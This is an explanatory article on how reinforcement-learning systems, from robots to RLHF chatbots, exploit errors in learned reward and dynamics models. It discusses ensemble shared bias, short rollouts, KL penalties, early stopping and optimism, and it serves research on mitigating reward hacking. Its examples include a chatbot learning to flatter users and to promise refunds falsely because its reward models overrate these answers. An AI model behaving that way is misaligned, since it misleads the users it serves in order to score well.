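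A bias in the human labels is an error of this kind. If raters overrate long answers, every reward model trained on their labels learns to do so too, and more labels make the models agree more closely. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get from training on the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share. The flipped labels in the experiment by Coste and colleagues were easier to handle because they favoured no particular kind of answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where either the model or human preferences are uncertain, but raters who agree on a mistake show no such uncertainty.

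Dynamics ensembles share errors too. Five networks with the same architecture may all blur the same thin wall. If they receive images through the same frozen encoder, none of them gets the information it discards. The account of ensemble disagreement in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) depends on the networks sharing a frozen encoder.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) takes the more usual view that prediction errors outside the data correlate highly with estimated uncertainty. In one family of world models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error in situations typical of the task policy, but only 0.03 under random actions. The correlation weakened as the starting situations and actions moved away from the data. A policy that exploits the model also moves away from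 the data, where the uncertainty estimate is most needed and may fail.

Unobserved variables also cause shared errors. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but the records don't include how ill anyone looked. Patients who receive the drug die more often, so all five models predict that it is harmful, and adding more records lowers their estimated uncertainty without correcting the error. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) treats uncertainty due to hidden variables as a separate kind and measures it separately. In its tests on sepsis data, ordinary model uncertainty shrank as the dataset grew, while the measure for hidden variables rose with the hidden variable's influence.

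So dynamics ensembles, like reward ensembles, can fail to detect an error that all their members share. But trying the policy can reveal an error in the dynamics models. A controlled trial of the drug would expose the error even if a thousand models agreed on it, while another round of labels from the same raters would repeat their bias.

### Short rollouts

Janner and colleagues, who found little exploitation, start each imagined rollout from a recorded real state and run the policy in the model for only a few steps, so errors have little time to build up. The policy can still learn long tasks because a network called a value function estimates the return from the last imagined state onwards. The method learned from less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) uses an uncertainty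 estimate to judge where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly.

In offline training, the value function can cause failures even when the dynamics are correct. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones and kept everything else the same. Methods such as MOPO then failed completely on most tasks, although the change should have improved their performance.

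The problem came from states that a rollout can reach only on its last step. Training uses the values of these states to update those of earlier ones, but never corrects them, because no rollout continues from there. If the network overestimates one of these values, the policy learns to reach that state and the overestimate spreads to earlier states. Model exploitation could explain the resulting values only if the model's rewards were around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

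Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties succeeded on the standard benchmark mainly because they happened to counteract this problem. MOPO's results there are therefore good evidence that the penalty improves policies, but weaker evidence that it does so by keeping them from exploiting model errors. Longer rollouts should leave fewer such states, which fits the finding in *Revisiting Design Choices* that much longer rollouts with larger penalties usually worked better.

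Instead of cutting a rollout short, an engineer can give its unreliable parts less weight. Chen and colleagues do this with the network they trained to recognize hallucinated video. If R is the reward for a short segment and H its hallucination score, from 0 to 1, the policy receives

R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

With α = 0.3, an apparent success with H = 0.8 counts for 0.76 instead of 1. They tested this on three suites of LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark:

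| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without down-weighting | 69.2% | 49.6% | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| With down-weighting, α = 0.3 | 77.2% | 52.2% | 61.6% | 63.7% |

Only the Spatial result clearly supports the method. If each suite had about 500 trials, as the figures suggest, the other two differences could be due to chance. Raising α to 1 brought Goal up to 66.2%, but choosing α by its result on the test tasks overstates the method's performance. On a real humanoid robot, down-weighting led to 32 successes in 40 trials, against 29 for the comparison method, a difference that could also be due to chance.

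Unlike disagreement, the hallucination score can detect errors that all the models in an ensemble share, because its network was trained on recordings of real runs. A developer could similarly train a network to predict where a reward model will be wrong, but careful human judges would have to supply the examples.

Lambert and Calandra point out that single-response RLHF treats the whole response as one action, so there is no rollout to shorten. Cutting the response off halfway would only give the reward model half an answer to score. Rollout length does matter when a chatbot trains with simulated users or web pages.

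### Replanning after each observation

A robot can also limit errors while it is working by planning several steps ahead, taking the first one, checking its position, and planning again from there. Suppose the model predicts that each step moves the robot 1 metre, but its wheels slip and it moves 0.9 metres. After ten steps without checking, it is 1 metre from its predicted position. If it checks after every step, each new plan starts from the right position, and the prediction for the next step is off by only 0.1 metres.

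Replanning corrects the estimated state but not the model. In case A, the robot pushes against the wall, sees that it is still in front of it, and plans again with the same dynamics model. The shortcut still looks best, so the robot pushes again. It needs to update the model with the result of the push, or at least remember that the action failed.

Even that doesn't help in case B, because each new image shows the robot approaching the panel as predicted, and the reward model scores the reflection as the goal every time. Likewise, if a chatbot picks each message using a reward model that overrates flattery, it will flatter the user in every turn. The user's replies are real observations, but they correct the reward model only if someone turns them into labels.

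### Staying close to a known policy

The usual restraint in RLHF is a KL penalty, with which the policy maximizes

average reward − w × KL divergence from the starting policy

The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/w), where r is the reward model's score and w is the penalty weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this formula to show that the effect of a reward error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. If a reward model overrates one response by 3 points, that response's odds relative to a correctly scored one rise by a factor of exp(3/w). Halving w squares this factor, which is about 20 at w = 1 and about 400 at w = 0.5.

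Some offline methods also keep the policy close to a reference, the policy that collected the data. This keeps the new policy in situations that the learned model's training data covers. In RLHF, the starting policy and the source of the reward model's data can differ. In the chatbot experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, people compared responses written by a 52-billion-parameter model, but the KL penalty kept the policy near another model, fine-tuned on some of the preferred responses. A KL penalty mainly preserves what the starting policy already does well, such as writing fluent text. It protects against reward errors to the extent that the starting policy rarely triggers them.

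Small differences in behaviour can also take a robot far from the data. A policy that departs from the recorded one in 1% of its actions has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 100 steps, and each departure may lead to a state the data doesn't cover. In RLHF, the KL divergence of a whole response already adds up the changes to every word.

Staying close to the recorded behaviour limits improvement as well as damage. On the jumping cheetah, three methods that did this scored between 17 and 1,070, less than the best run in the data and far less than MOPO. But with recordings from a single mediocre policy for a two-legged walker, one of them scored 81 and MOPO scored 18. Yu and colleagues suspect that these recordings had too little variety for a model to generalize from.

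Early stopping limits the distance without a penalty. The engineer saves the policy at intervals and keeps the version that does best on a trusted test. Real runs can serve as the test for a robot, but a chatbot needs a judge that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. Quality fell in more of the reinforcement-learning results when PaLM 2 was the judge, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model could have stopped too late. The tests also have to be frequent, because the collapse in one of the mathematics experiments came only five updates after the first warning.

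### Seeking out uncertainty

Changing the minus sign in MOPO's formula to a plus turns the penalty into a bonus, so the policy seeks out uncertain states. This approach, called optimism, works well when the robot can collect new data. If the ensemble's predictions differ about a wall in the maze, the robot goes there for the bonus and records whether the wall is solid. After the models are retrained on that data, their predictions match and the bonus disappears. If the robot can't collect new data, the bonus remains and the policy keeps pursuing the error. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction between training with and without real interaction.

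The formula from Hahami and colleagues also becomes optimistic if its signs are reversed. At β = 1, it then gives a reward of 7.4 to the strange answer, which scored 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The policy will write more such answers, but writing them doesn't show whether they are good, so someone has to judge them. The bonus disappears only after the reward models have trained on those judgments.

Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving, which found that using disagreement between language reward models to choose which comparisons people label worked no better than choosing at random. This method also misses answers that every model overrates, because the models agree on them. Developers should therefore reserve some labels for high-scoring answers on which the models agree.

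Optimism is suitable only where mistakes do little harm. A robot can learn about a wall by bumping into it gently, but a hospital can't give patients a drug just because its models predict different effects.

### Choosing restraints for a robot and a chatbot

Suppose a robot arm has to put plastic cups on a shelf, and a scale under the shelf confirms each success. The reward is reliable, so the engineer only has to worry about errors in the dynamics models. For a fast grip, five dynamics models predict success rates of 96%, 95%, 94%, 60% and 55%. For a slow grip, all five predict 75%. The fast grip has a higher average (80%) but a lower minimum (55%).

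If the robot isn't available for tests, the engineer should choose the slow grip. If it is, twenty real attempts with the fast grip are more useful than a carefully tuned penalty, because dropping a plastic cup does almost no harm. If 18 of them succeed, the engineer can add the attempts to the log, retrain the models, and continue training the policy with short rollouts from recorded states. In operation, the arm should replan after each camera image. With wine glasses, it would be better to keep the slow grip until the fast one has worked reliably on plastic cups.

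Now suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot about a refund. The correct answer is that the company doesn't give one, but the chatbot could also promise one. Raters who don't know the company's rules prefer the promise, so all five reward models give it 8 points and the correct answer 6. The promise scores higher whether we use the mean, the lowest score or the mean minus a variance penalty. There is no rollout to shorten, and the same reward models will score any new answer the chatbot drafts.

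A KL penalty can help if the starting policy rarely makes false promises. Suppose it is 100 times as likely to give the correct answer as the false promise. With a penalty weight of w = 1, the promise's 2-point lead in reward multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, so the correct answer remains about 14 times as likely. At w = 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the promise becomes about 220 times as likely as the correct answer. The developer should therefore keep the penalty strong and pay people who know the refund rules to check a sample of answers, including some that all five reward models rate highly. Once the retrained reward models score the false promise below the correct answer, the developer can try a weaker penalty.
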